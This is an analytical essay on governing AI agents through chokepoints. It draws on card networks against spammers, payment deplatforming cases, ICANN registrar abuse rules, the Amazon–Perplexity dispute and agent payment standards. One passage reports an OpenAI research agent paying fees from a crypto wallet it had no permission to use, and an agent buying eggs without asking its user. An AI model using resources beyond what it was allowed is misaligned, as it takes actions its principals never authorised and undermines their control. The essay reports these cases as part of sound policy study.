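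There is better evidence of ordinary blocking. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) reports that Amazon blocked ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using data from Slack, its messaging service. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes agent tools, and wants a legal right of access. But the Salesforce example is a problem for supporters of platform duties, because Salesforce sells one of the twelve large agent platforms. A law could therefore give safety powers over agents to a company that already restricts other companies' AI tools.

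### Amazon, Perplexity and the duty to let agents in

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the browser visits sites from the user's own computer, while the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click.

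Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* reports that Amazon also accused the assistant of posing as Google Chrome, exposing customers to attack, and generating automated ad views that were costly to filter out. Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of bullying in response. Chaffer thinks Amazon's security concerns deserve serious attention, partly because Cloudflare had documented Perplexity getting around blocks on other sites. Amazon therefore had both safety and commercial reasons for the ban, and may well have believed in both.

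In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity from Amazon's computers, but an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses those computers and that the assistant is only a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian computer crime law. EFF, a digital rights group that had advised the court, agreed with the ruling. Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

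The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. The ruling also depends on Comet running on the user's computer. An agent in AgentCore's browser visits websites from Amazon's machines, so a court might see the platform as the one gaining access. If so, people who want to shop with an agent would have another reason to run it on their own computers, where no agent platform can monitor it.

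The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, points out that websites need the power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but will claim more of that power than they need. Rules about agents have the same problem. A duty to exclude unsafe agents would give Amazon an excuse to refuse the bottling company's agent, which wants to compare seals in Amazon's shop with seals elsewhere. A duty to admit agents, like the one in Senator Warner's S. 5051, would limit that excuse, but could also make Amazon hesitate to block an agent with a serious flaw.

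Chaffer suggests that the user's permission should determine whom an agent acts for, while the website's permission determines where it may act. The distinction is helpful, but it leaves Amazon free to refuse a competitor's agent.

The two duties could work together if a shop had to admit any agent that met published security requirements, but could suspend one immediately over a specific threat and then had to produce its evidence within a few days. The shop shouldn't be liable for harm caused by an agent it had to admit, unless it ignored a warning. Without that protection, it could be sued whether it refused the agent or admitted it.

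### Limiting the gatekeeper's power

The easiest remedy is to publish criteria, as Cloudflare already does. Published criteria work best for things anyone can check, such as whether a signature is valid. Cloudflare's criterion of "non-abusive behaviour" leaves much more to its own judgement. Platforms also can't publish all their fraud rules. If a platform announced that it reviewed batches of more than 500 invoices, a fraudster would avoid review by sending 499.

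Criteria are of little use to a company that doesn't know which one it failed. Laxman writes that companies had found Cloudflare's submission process "a black box", and promises that Cloudflare will now give reasons for each rejection. But Cloudflare's documentation says the dashboard does not show the reason and tells people to contact support. One of these statements may be out of date, but a rejected company would have trouble telling which.

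Hearing appeals takes more time than giving reasons. In the earlier example, platforms wrongly flagged about 700 harmless tasks. If each led to a half-hour appeal, one reviewer would need almost nine weeks to hear them all. A small business that does its billing through an agent can't wait that long, so a platform should keep the account open during an appeal where it can and hold only the suspicious invoices.

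Lawmakers often limit such rules to large companies. Boulos notes that the ACCESS Act, another of Warner's bills, applies only to platforms above a certain size. A size threshold makes sense for a duty to admit agents, because a small shop that refuses them does little harm to competition, but it makes less sense for safety, since the fraudster could easily move to an exempt platform. Basic identity checks could apply to every platform, while only large ones would have to offer formal appeals and publish statistics.

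Traffic minimums can also exclude legitimate agents that make few requests. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. An agent that buys a few pump seals a week would never have qualified on its own. The two tests in the newer documentation don't mention a minimum.

Competing registers would let a rejected agent apply elsewhere, but bad agents could do this too. Suppose there are five registers, and each independently accepts 2 percent of bad agents and rejects 5 percent of good ones. A website that trusts any of the five could let in almost 10 percent of bad agents, because they can try each register in turn. A website that requires approval from all five would let in hardly any bad agents, but would turn away about 23 percent of good ones. Most websites would probably avoid this trade-off by relying on one well-known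 register, perhaps the default one.

Separating safety decisions from commercial ones is the remedy that best fits the evidence. An outside body could write the safety rules and hear appeals, while platforms could apply the rules, since they can see what agents are doing. Platforms would have to hold their own agents to the same rules, so Amazon's shopping agent would face the same security test as Comet. Kapoor and colleagues mention the stronger option of barring large platforms from controlling agents in sensitive areas such as banking and healthcare.

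Under separation, a website could still refuse agents in order to protect its advertising. But it would have to give that as the reason, so a competition regulator could consider the refusal without first working out whether the agent was dangerous.

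## What happened when payment processors were used to police others?

Card networks policed online sellers long before anyone suggested that agent platforms should police agents. They helped shut down much of a trade in pirated software. They and other payment companies have also cut off lawful businesses and given them little chance to object.

### How a card payment works

Suppose the bottling company pays for its €150 pump seal by card. The supplier sends the card details and the price to its own bank, the acquiring bank, often through a processor such as Stripe. The acquiring bank uses a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to ask the bank that issued the card for approval. The issuing bank checks that the money is there, considers details such as the type of shop, and sets the €150 aside. The money usually moves a day or so later.

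The acquiring bank takes most of the risk because a cardholder can dispute a payment months later, and if the seller has disappeared by then, the bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore impose stricter terms on risky sellers, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale in fees, while a risky seller might pay 10 percent or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. An online pharmacy taking $1 million a month could have about $600,000 tied up, and could lose all of it if somebody reported the pharmacy for a crime.

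Losing card payments can close a business because most online customers don't pay any other way. One large online pharmacy received over 95 percent of its revenue through card networks.

The networks can police sellers indirectly, through acquiring banks. They can fine a bank that serves a forbidden seller, or stop it from opening accounts for any seller. These powers come from contracts, so a seller can lose its account without a court reviewing the case.

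### Following spam to the bank

The best evidence of how much power this gives the networks comes from a study of spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They looked at sites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these sites belonged to affiliate programmes, businesses that run the shops, take the payments and pay spammers a commission. The researchers then bought goods from the programmes and asked the bank that issued their cards where the money had gone.

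Researchers got transaction records for 76 purchases, and the payments had gone through only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods.

That percentage measures advertising, not sales. The researchers bought from only some of the sites and assumed that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which their purchases largely confirmed. They weighted each site by the amount of spam that advertised it, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold very little would count for a lot.

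There are thousands of banks, but few will knowingly take such customers, and changing banks is slow. A spammer could buy a new web address for under a dollar. The researchers couldn't find anyone who would provide a working payment account in less than five days, even through a middleman. They kept placing orders for another four months and saw only one new bank.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that US banks refuse certain card payments to the acquiring banks that served spammers. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list of those acquiring banks, probably faster than sellers could find new ones.

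### What happened when banks closed accounts

Brand owners soon tried something similar. A software company would buy a pirated copy of its own product and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the seller or face a fine.

Several of the same researchers then tracked 40 affiliate programmes over two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 purchases, completed 429, and compared the results with records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account that received a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

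The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone quiet.

| Next purchase | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly made sellers change banks. Accounts with a complaint were only slightly more likely than those without one to be followed by no further successful purchases. Among drug sellers, this was true of 13 percent of accounts with a complaint and 18 percent of those without. Among software sellers, the figures were 38 percent and 18 percent, but only 16 software accounts had received complaints.

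These figures probably understate the damage. A programme that lost three accounts before it closed would appear in the table as two changes of bank and one closure. A seller that changed banks could also forfeit more than $1 million in held-back revenue. But some sellers had learned to recognise test buyers, so a failed purchase didn't always mean that a programme had lost its bank.

The campaign against pirated software was the most successful. One large manufacturer targeted every programme selling it and complained about each new account. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member later wrote that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because the manufacturer persisted, since no bank wants a customer whose account is sure to bring complaints.

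Drug sellers had more money and adapted better. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also put off real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were now going through. Others replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, since only the owner of a brand could complain about its misuse. Similarly, two programmes selling pirated software dropped the products of the company that had complained and kept selling pirated copies of other companies' products.

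Sellers also lied to the banks about what they sold. Every seller's account has a code for the type of goods it sells. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of the drug purchases had the right code. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies, and by mid-2012 almost 70 percent of purchases had the wrong code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out.

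A few programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead, apparently without success. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments could also limit "booters", services that knock websites offline for a fee.

So payment companies can seriously damage an illegal trade if somebody keeps complaining. The card studies tracked the sellers' banks, not the total trade, so they don't show whether people bought fewer fake drugs overall.

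### WikiLeaks, Operation Choke Point and adult games

Besides pill spammers, payment companies have used this power against people whom no court had found guilty of anything.

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Within ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling its donations. Each company decided separately and cited its own rules, such as PayPal's ban on promoting illegal activity. PayPal later pointed to a US State Department letter telling WikiLeaks that it held the documents illegally. Nobody had charged the organization with a crime. WikiLeaks said in 2011 that the blockade had cost it 95 percent of its revenue.

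WikiLeaks had no independent body to appeal to. DataCell, the Icelandic company that collected its donations, had to sue Valitor, the payment company that had cut it off. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in DataCell's favour in April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began, and the ruling bound only Valitor. In 2019 a Reykjavik court awarded damages of about 1.2 billion krónur, then roughly $10 million. (Valitor had been less careful about some other customers. McCoy and colleagues found that it processed four of their purchases from drug spammers.)

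In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which used a 1989 law on bank fraud to investigate banks and processors that handled money for fraudulent sellers. Many of its targets served payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. Four Oaks, a small bank in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million to settle one case.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, had also published examples of business types that it associated with high risk. They included payday lenders, but also gun sellers, coin dealers and pornography businesses. A bank that wanted to avoid trouble could drop every customer in a listed category, and some lawful businesses said this had happened to them. They had no official decision to appeal, because formally the bank, not a regulator, had closed the account.

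The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Internal reviews the next year found no deliberate campaign against lawful businesses, although the FDIC's inspector general criticised how some officials had treated payday lending. The Department of Justice said in August 2017 that the operation was over. Payday lenders who had sued the FDIC settled in 2019, receiving a statement of the agency's policy but no money. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to remove "reputation risk", the idea that a customer could embarrass its bank, from their guidance.

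In the most recent case, in July 2025, the Australian group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold video games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed hundreds of adult games and banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, and later restored the free ones.

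It is hard to say who made this decision. Mastercard said it had not reviewed any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule. That rule forbids sales that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, could damage its brand. Both accounts could be true, since a nervous processor might apply a vague rule more strictly than Mastercard would. But a developer who wanted a lawful game restored could ask only the shop, which said the decision wasn't really its own.

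The pirated software campaign avoided most of this because the brand owner could confirm that a product was fake. WikiLeaks faced an untested accusation, and the other two cases involved lists or rules that also covered lawful businesses. The same could easily happen with agent platforms. If a regulator told Amazon to be careful with "high-risk" agents, Amazon might stop hosting agents that send invoices, including honest ones.

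### The case for controlling agents through money

Payment companies might police agents themselves. Denton made the case for this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025). He works on payments at the Bank of England but was giving his own views.

Denton notes that agents able to make payments can hire people, rent more computing power or buy advertising. Payments are easy to count, and they pass through a few institutions that can see and block them. Governments already use those institutions to fight money laundering and enforce sanctions. These controls are far from perfect, but they make undesirable activity harder. Denton thinks the same approach could work for agents, and that cutting off an agent's payments could serve as a "kill switch".

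He lists five possible rules:

1. People would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Payment companies would manage the interfaces that agents use more closely.
3. Agents' wallets would have limits on what they could buy or how much they could spend.
4. Payment companies would flag unusual payments and pass them on for review.
5. Authorities would have powers, set up in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

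One attraction is that authorities could relax these rules if agents proved less dangerous than feared. People would also keep control of their own money, because the rules would apply only to agents.

For that to work, a bank has to know that an agent is paying. If the maintenance manager gives the purchasing agent the company's card number, the bank may see an ordinary purchase. The same problem applies to the payment limits Hadfield and colleagues suggest and the small transaction fee Broughel proposed in his response to Cowen and Pearson.

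Denton also exaggerates when he writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". An agent doesn't need money to break into a server or send the police a false tip. It might also use somebody else's money. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model paid fees on a test network from a wallet it had no permission to use, although the tokens were worth very little.

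Spending limits are more useful against honest mistakes, but they don't prevent all of those either. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A €200 limit wouldn't have stopped that purchase.

### How agents pay now

Card networks now want agents as customers. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets agents such as Meta's Muse buy from shops and pay parking tickets. In October Mastercard showed a tool that lets a small business give an agent a budget, $400 in one demonstration, to create and run an advertising campaign. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that personal agents like Muse had made agent shopping take off sooner than the industry expected.

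That tool uses x402, an open standard for paying over the web. When an agent requests something that costs money, such as a page of data, the website replies with a request for payment. The agent pays and repeats its request. The standard is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers reserved in 1997 but hardly anyone used. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402. Most early payments were in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

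The amounts paid through x402 are small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on research Visa paid for, counts about $15 million in 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, after removing test payments and fake trades. It puts the average payment at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents.

More recent counts cover Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports a study that found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million. The studies covered different networks and may have filtered out different payments, so they don't show that spending has tripled since April. The researchers behind the Base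 study also warned that totals are little guide to whether anybody received a service in return. The $44.1 million is tiny next to the trillions of dollars that people spend on Visa cards each year.

### Can agents get around the banks with cryptocurrency?

Denton gives three reasons why financial controls could still constrain an agent that holds cryptocurrency in a wallet no bank controls. Most hiring and buying still goes through the regulated financial system. People who use cryptocurrency generally have to convert it to or from ordinary money, and authorities can watch those conversions. Even decentralised networks tend to develop large intermediaries, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

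Events since then partly support the third reply. The x402 Foundation, which now maintains the standard, began work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google and Amazon's cloud business, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The standard supports cards as well as stablecoins. Many agents that use x402 will therefore probably still pay through a large company that can refuse them. But the foundation doesn't process the payments, so it can't cut anyone off, and anyone can use x402 without asking permission, as with MCP.

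Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, suggests that websites could also use these systems to check an agent's identity, even when no payment is due. An agent that pays through x402 can sign with its wallet, and she argues that this signature identifies the user who authorised the agent. But a wallet, like the keys in Cloudflare's system, is only a pseudonym, so the website would also need a record linking it to a person. Srinivasan warns that if only a few companies can vouch for agents, they could form a cartel.

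Cryptocurrency generally helps wrongdoers more when they need to make payments than when they need to collect them. An AI agent renting a server needs only one seller who accepts stablecoins. An invoice fraudster needs thousands of ordinary firms to pay him, and a request for cryptocurrency would make many of them suspicious. Software pirates had a similar problem with Bitcoin in 2012. Far more people can pay in cryptocurrency now, and ransomware victims do so when they feel they have no choice, but a small firm that receives a bill for office cleaning doesn't face that pressure.

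Cryptocurrency also makes mistakes harder to fix. A cardholder can dispute a payment, but someone who pays in stablecoins normally gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Even card disputes may not suit agents well. Visa notes that dispute rules assume one clear order made at human speed, and that nobody has a settled way to undo a payment that has passed through a chain of agents.

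### Would agent platforms have the same power?

Payment companies had power over spammers because hardly any banks would take spammers as customers. A fraudster with an agent has more options, because he can rent an ordinary server from a company that has no idea what he is doing with it. Market concentration doesn't capture this difference, since it looks about the same in both industries. Two card networks dominate payments in Western countries, and a dozen companies run the large agent platforms. Nobody has yet traced a large number of harmful agents to the companies that hosted them, as Levchenko and colleagues traced spam to banks. Such a study would be a better guide than market share to whether platforms are a chokepoint for harm.

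The offence was also clearer with payments, because a software company knows whether it has authorised a shop to sell its products, so a bank could act on its complaint without much investigation. An agent platform looking at 3,000 invoices can't tell whether anyone did the work, but the firms that receive them can, which is an argument for acting on victims' complaints. However, sellers of fake drugs got around a rule that relied on one type of complainant.

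Payments are easier to reverse than most of what agents do. A bank can refund a customer out of money it has held back from the seller. An agent platform can't unsend an email or make a temp agency forget about a driver's chemotherapy. It also holds no money for victims unless it asks customers for a deposit, similar to the capital requirement that Cowen and Pearson explore.

The largest difference is how easily a wrongdoer can replace what he has lost. A spammer who lost his bank could spend weeks looking for another and might forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the invoice fraudster can move his agent in an afternoon and lose almost nothing. The persistence that wore down the software pirates would therefore achieve much less against him.

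But the fraudster still has to get paid. A fake invoice has to tell the victim where to send the money, so a firm that spots one can report the account to the bank immediately, without a test purchase. The bank can freeze the account whether the agent ran on AgentCore or an old laptop. The fraudster may have other accounts, perhaps in other people's names, but accounts are harder to replace than an agent. This works only for crimes that bring in money through a bank, so it would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach.

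## What happened when domain registrars were made to act on abuse?

The pill spammers who needed banks also needed domain names, which were much easier to replace. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, have still faced years of pressure to police their customers, and since April 2024 their contracts have required them to act on some kinds of abuse. Domain names resemble agent registers and tool registries more closely than card payments do, because a domain name is also an entry in a list that the list's operator can remove.

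### Who controls a domain name

Suppose the invoice fraudster buys a .com name that resembles a cleaning company's and puts a link to it in his emails. When a victim clicks the link, her computer has to find the numerical address for that name. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) describes this lookup from the top down. The root, which the whole internet shares, lists the servers that handle .com. Those servers list the servers that handle the fraudster's name, which supply the address of his website.

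The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates the domain name system. It has a contract with one registry for each ending, such as Verisign for .com, which keeps the database of names and publishes the working ones. It also has a contract with each registrar, such as GoDaddy, which sells names to the public. Buyers agree to the registrar's terms, so ICANN has no contract with a fraudster who buys a name, but it can penalise a registrar that ignores complaints about him.

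These contracts cover generic endings such as .com and .shop. National endings, such as Denmark's .dk, mostly have their own rules. *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026) reports that generic endings account for 63 percent of all domain names and about 82 percent of those on security companies' blocklists.

A registrar can suspend a domain name by setting its status to "client hold", which removes it from the published list of domains so that it no longer leads anywhere. But a fraudster's website stays on its server, and he can connect another name to it within minutes. The invoices he has already sent also stay in people's inboxes, with his bank details on them.

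Suspending a domain can also take down legitimate services. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* gives the example of a car dealership whose domain is being used for a password-stealing page, probably because criminals broke into one franchisee's part of the site. The registrar can't remove only that part, and suspending the domain would cut off every other franchisee and the company's email. The registrar in the example therefore tells the dealership to remove the page by a certain date.

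### What the contracts require

Registries and registrars themselves voted on the 2024 changes. According to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, the changes won 80 percent approval among registries and 94 percent among registrars.

A registrar that has "actionable evidence" of abuse must now promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. Evidence is actionable if it allows a reasonable judgement. One of ICANN's examples is a screenshot of a fake bank page with its full web address, which would usually be enough. A registry can act itself or pass the evidence to the registrar. There is no fixed deadline, but in another of ICANN's examples, a registrar finds that a five-day-old domain name leads only to a fake bank login and suspends it within two business days. The rule is similar to the notice rule in US copyright law, but it also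 covers evidence that the registrar finds for itself. ICANN encourages registrars to look for abuse but doesn't require them to.

The duty covers five kinds of abuse: malware, networks of hijacked computers, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of the other four. It excludes most website content, such as a shop selling fake handbags, which may be illegal, because ICANN's bylaws don't let it regulate content. It's doubtful whether the duty covers the fake invoices, because phishing means tricking people into revealing secrets such as passwords, and a plain invoice is only a request for money.

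### Has abuse fallen?

According to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations in the first two years and resolved more than 480 of them, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domain names. NiceNIC is itself a registrar, and by Rose and Aaron's count, 88 percent of the new generic names it sold in 2025 were later blocklisted, the highest share of any registrar they list.

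The 25,000 names are a tiny part of the problem. Customers registered 85 million generic names in 2025, and by May 2026 blocklists included 8.5 million of them, or 10 percent. Rose and Aaron project that criminals bought about 16.8 million, counting later listings and related names that blocklists miss. Five registrars sold half of the names on the blocklists.

This comparison is a little unfair to ICANN. Registrars suspend many names without its involvement, and blocklists include scams that its contracts don't cover. An industry group has also criticised the research, though *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, the researchers' reply in CircleID, defends blocklists as reliable.

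SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* reports a more encouraging result, with the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rising from 84 to 94 percent by the end of 2024. But this figure covers only domain names that somebody reported, and criminals who lose names faster can buy more of them.

Complaint figures are also inconclusive. ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints in the year to June 2026, 97 percent of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). "Invalid" means that ICANN can't pursue the complaint under its contracts, so the domain name may still have been harmful. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* notes that the available data can't show whether enforcement has become more effective. In April 2026, ICANN presented a plan to look for registrars' failures that complaints and audits miss.

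In August 2026, ICANN withdrew a registrar's accreditation over abuse for the first time. The registrar, an Estonian company called Trustname, had advertised itself as "bulletproof" and received four breach notices in 78 days. The median share of its domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 percent in January to about 10 percent in August, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. Domain Incite reports that ICANN had accused Trustname of letting abusive customers move their domains elsewhere instead of suspending them.

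NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) rightly concludes that the new rules are enforceable, but ICANN took more than two years to use them to terminate a registrar. Trustname's customers keep their domain names, which ICANN transfers in bulk to another registrar, so any fraudsters among them can carry on until the new registrar catches them.

### One bad name, thousands of related ones

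ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) points out that a registrar that suspends one malicious domain name has no contractual duty to check whether the same customer owns others. This matters because criminals buy names in bulk. FUNNULL, a company that provides internet infrastructure to scammers, kept buying names, some from US registrars, after the United States sanctioned it in May 2025.

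Many of FUNNULL's domain names were numbers followed by .loan. Rose and Aaron found 76,892 .loan names on blocklists, and only about 7 percent of these disappeared from the published list within their first year. They used shared registrars, servers, registration times and naming patterns to identify nearly 32,000 more that probably belonged to the same buyers. All of these additional names were still working in September 2025.

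An ICANN working group now proposes that registrars check related domain names after a proven case of abuse. Commenters broadly support this but want safeguards against weak evidence, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. In a test using public technical data, ICANN's researchers found related names for 56.4 percent of the reported ones but caught only 4.6 percent of names before the blocklists did, according to Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*.

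Registrars should be able to do better, since they also have payment and account details. Agent platforms have these details too. A platform that closed the invoice fraudster's account could look for other accounts with the same payment card, which would be much easier than judging whether 3,000 invoices were genuine.

### How spammers moved from .cn to .ru

Liu and colleagues measured what spammers did when one part of the domain system became stricter. They collected web addresses from spam and compared them with registration records before and after two changes, one in China and one in the United States.

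For much of 2007 and 2008, a Chinese .cn domain name cost one yuan (about 10 to 15 US cents at the time) and required little paperwork. Spammers bought large numbers of them and abandoned them as they were added to blocklists. On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and limited who could register. The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. Much of the fall came just before the announcement, so some may have had inside information. From mid-January they registered Russian .ru names in about the same numbers as they had .cn names. In the meantime they used their old .cn names, which still worked, and the stock lasted about six weeks. The total volume of spam did not change. The move raised the spammers' costs slightly, but Liu and colleagues think the stock of old names softened even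 that increase.

The American case involved eNom, a large registrar. In September 2010 it agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies, to find customers who were selling drugs illegally. Liu and colleagues had identified 14,286 .com names used in spam to advertise pharmacies, 1,223 of them registered with eNom. By late January eNom had suspended 825 of its 1,223. The owners had moved another 151 to other registrars, 100 of them to a single competitor in three days, and 190 were still active at eNom.

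Suspension hurt spammers more than China's new rules did, because it took away names they had already paid for. But eNom had only 9 percent of the pharmacy names, and it made most of its suspensions on 22 December, three months after the agreement. An earlier study had found that one large spam operation used each name for less than six days on average, so spammers had probably finished using many of the suspended names. At $10 each, replacing all 825 would have cost $8,250, far less than losing a single bank account could cost a spammer.

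Liu and colleagues argue that a higher minimum price would probably slow spammers down if it applied worldwide, but not if only one country or registrar charged it. Rose and Aaron cite more recent research that associates each dollar off the price with a 49 percent increase in malicious registrations. A $10 minimum would cost the bottling company $10 for its one name and a spammer with 5,000 names $50,000. A similar fee for opening an account on an agent platform would deter much less abuse, because the invoice fraudster can send all his invoices with one agent.

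### Do identity checks help?

China's paper documents added expense but also served as an identity check. Denmark has a more convenient check, in which Danish buyers of .dk names verify their identity with the country's digital ID. The registry assesses foreign buyers for risk and asks the riskier ones for proof of identity. It introduced these checks in 2017 and reported that the share of .dk online shops suspected of infringing intellectual property, for example by selling counterfeit goods, then fell from more than 6 percent to less than 1 percent in about two years.

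This large fall suggests that criminals avoid names that can be traced to them. But the figures are the registry's own and don't show how many of the shops reopened under another ending, as the spammers did when they left .cn. Denmark also has an advantage because most of its adults already have a digital ID, while a registrar selling .com names worldwide has no equivalent.

ICANN's requirement is weaker. It gives registrars 15 days to verify a new customer's email address or phone number, normally by getting a reply. A spammer who uses a domain for six days has finished with it before the check is due. The governments that advise ICANN want to re-examine the 15-day limit, but they hadn't secured a change by June 2026.

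The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to put into national law by October 2024, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data, including the buyer's name, email address and phone number. They must also publish their verification procedures and answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. However, NIS2 doesn't require a check as strict as Denmark's. Under its preamble, companies should verify at least one way of contacting the buyer, and a fraudster can pass that check with a new email account.

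False registration details are a long-standing problem. *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse* notes that online criminals often register names through privacy or proxy services, which list their own details instead of the customer's. A fraudster could also use a stolen identity or pay somebody else to register. In slides on registration policies, Szurdi and Christin consider the effect of making false identities more expensive, but conclude that every policy against malicious registrations has negative side effects.

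Honest domain owners have good reasons for privacy too, because criminals can use public registration records for phishing and identity theft. Since EU data protection rules took effect in 2018, registrars have hidden most personal details from public view. Investigators therefore have to ask the registrar, which may refuse or have only false details. Under Hadfield and colleagues' plan for agents, a neutral party would release sensitive records through legal process. This would protect privacy in a similar way but have the same weakness if the records were false.

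### Why an agent can work without an entry

Control over domain names depends on nearly everyone using the same root. Once the .com registry stops publishing a name, the name stops working everywhere. Anyone can set up an alternative root, and a few people have, but almost no customers could find a shop listed only there.

Agents don't need a shared list, partly because they usually make the first contact. Nobody has to look them up, whereas visitors have to be able to find a website. The bottling company's agent can order a pump seal without being in any register, and the supplier will send it as long as somebody pays.

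Tools run only when agents call them, but agents that already have a tool can keep using it after the MCP Registry delists it. Suspending a domain name, by contrast, cuts off existing visitors as well as new ones.

The domain system could therefore help with some harmful tools, because a tool that runs on its publisher's server usually has a domain name. If the tool steals passwords, the registrar may have a duty to suspend the name, which would cut off every agent that uses the tool, including self-hosted agents. A tool registry that finds such a tool should delist it and send the evidence to the registrar. Suspension wouldn't stop a tool that runs entirely on the user's machine, although it might disable the address where the tool sends stolen passwords.

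### What would give an agent register similar force?

An agent register would become hard to avoid if banks, shops and other websites refused unregistered agents. For example, Estonia's planned agent code would matter much more if the tax office rejected agents without one.

A shop has little reason to be the first to refuse unregistered agents. Suppose the pump seal supplier receives 1,000 orders a month from agents, and only 100 come from registered ones. If it refused the rest, it would lose 900 orders, nearly all of them honest. If 950 came from registered agents, it would lose only 50. But owners have little reason to register their agents until shops start refusing unregistered ones. A government could break this deadlock by requiring registration first for its own services, or for a few dangerous purchases such as biological materials. Domain names never had this problem, because a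 name didn't work without an entry under the root.

Websites would also have to recognise unregistered agents. An unregistered domain name doesn't work, so nobody has to detect it, but a website that doesn't test every visitor can't refuse an unregistered agent that passes for a person. Signatures, such as the ones that Cloudflare checks, identify only the agents that use them.

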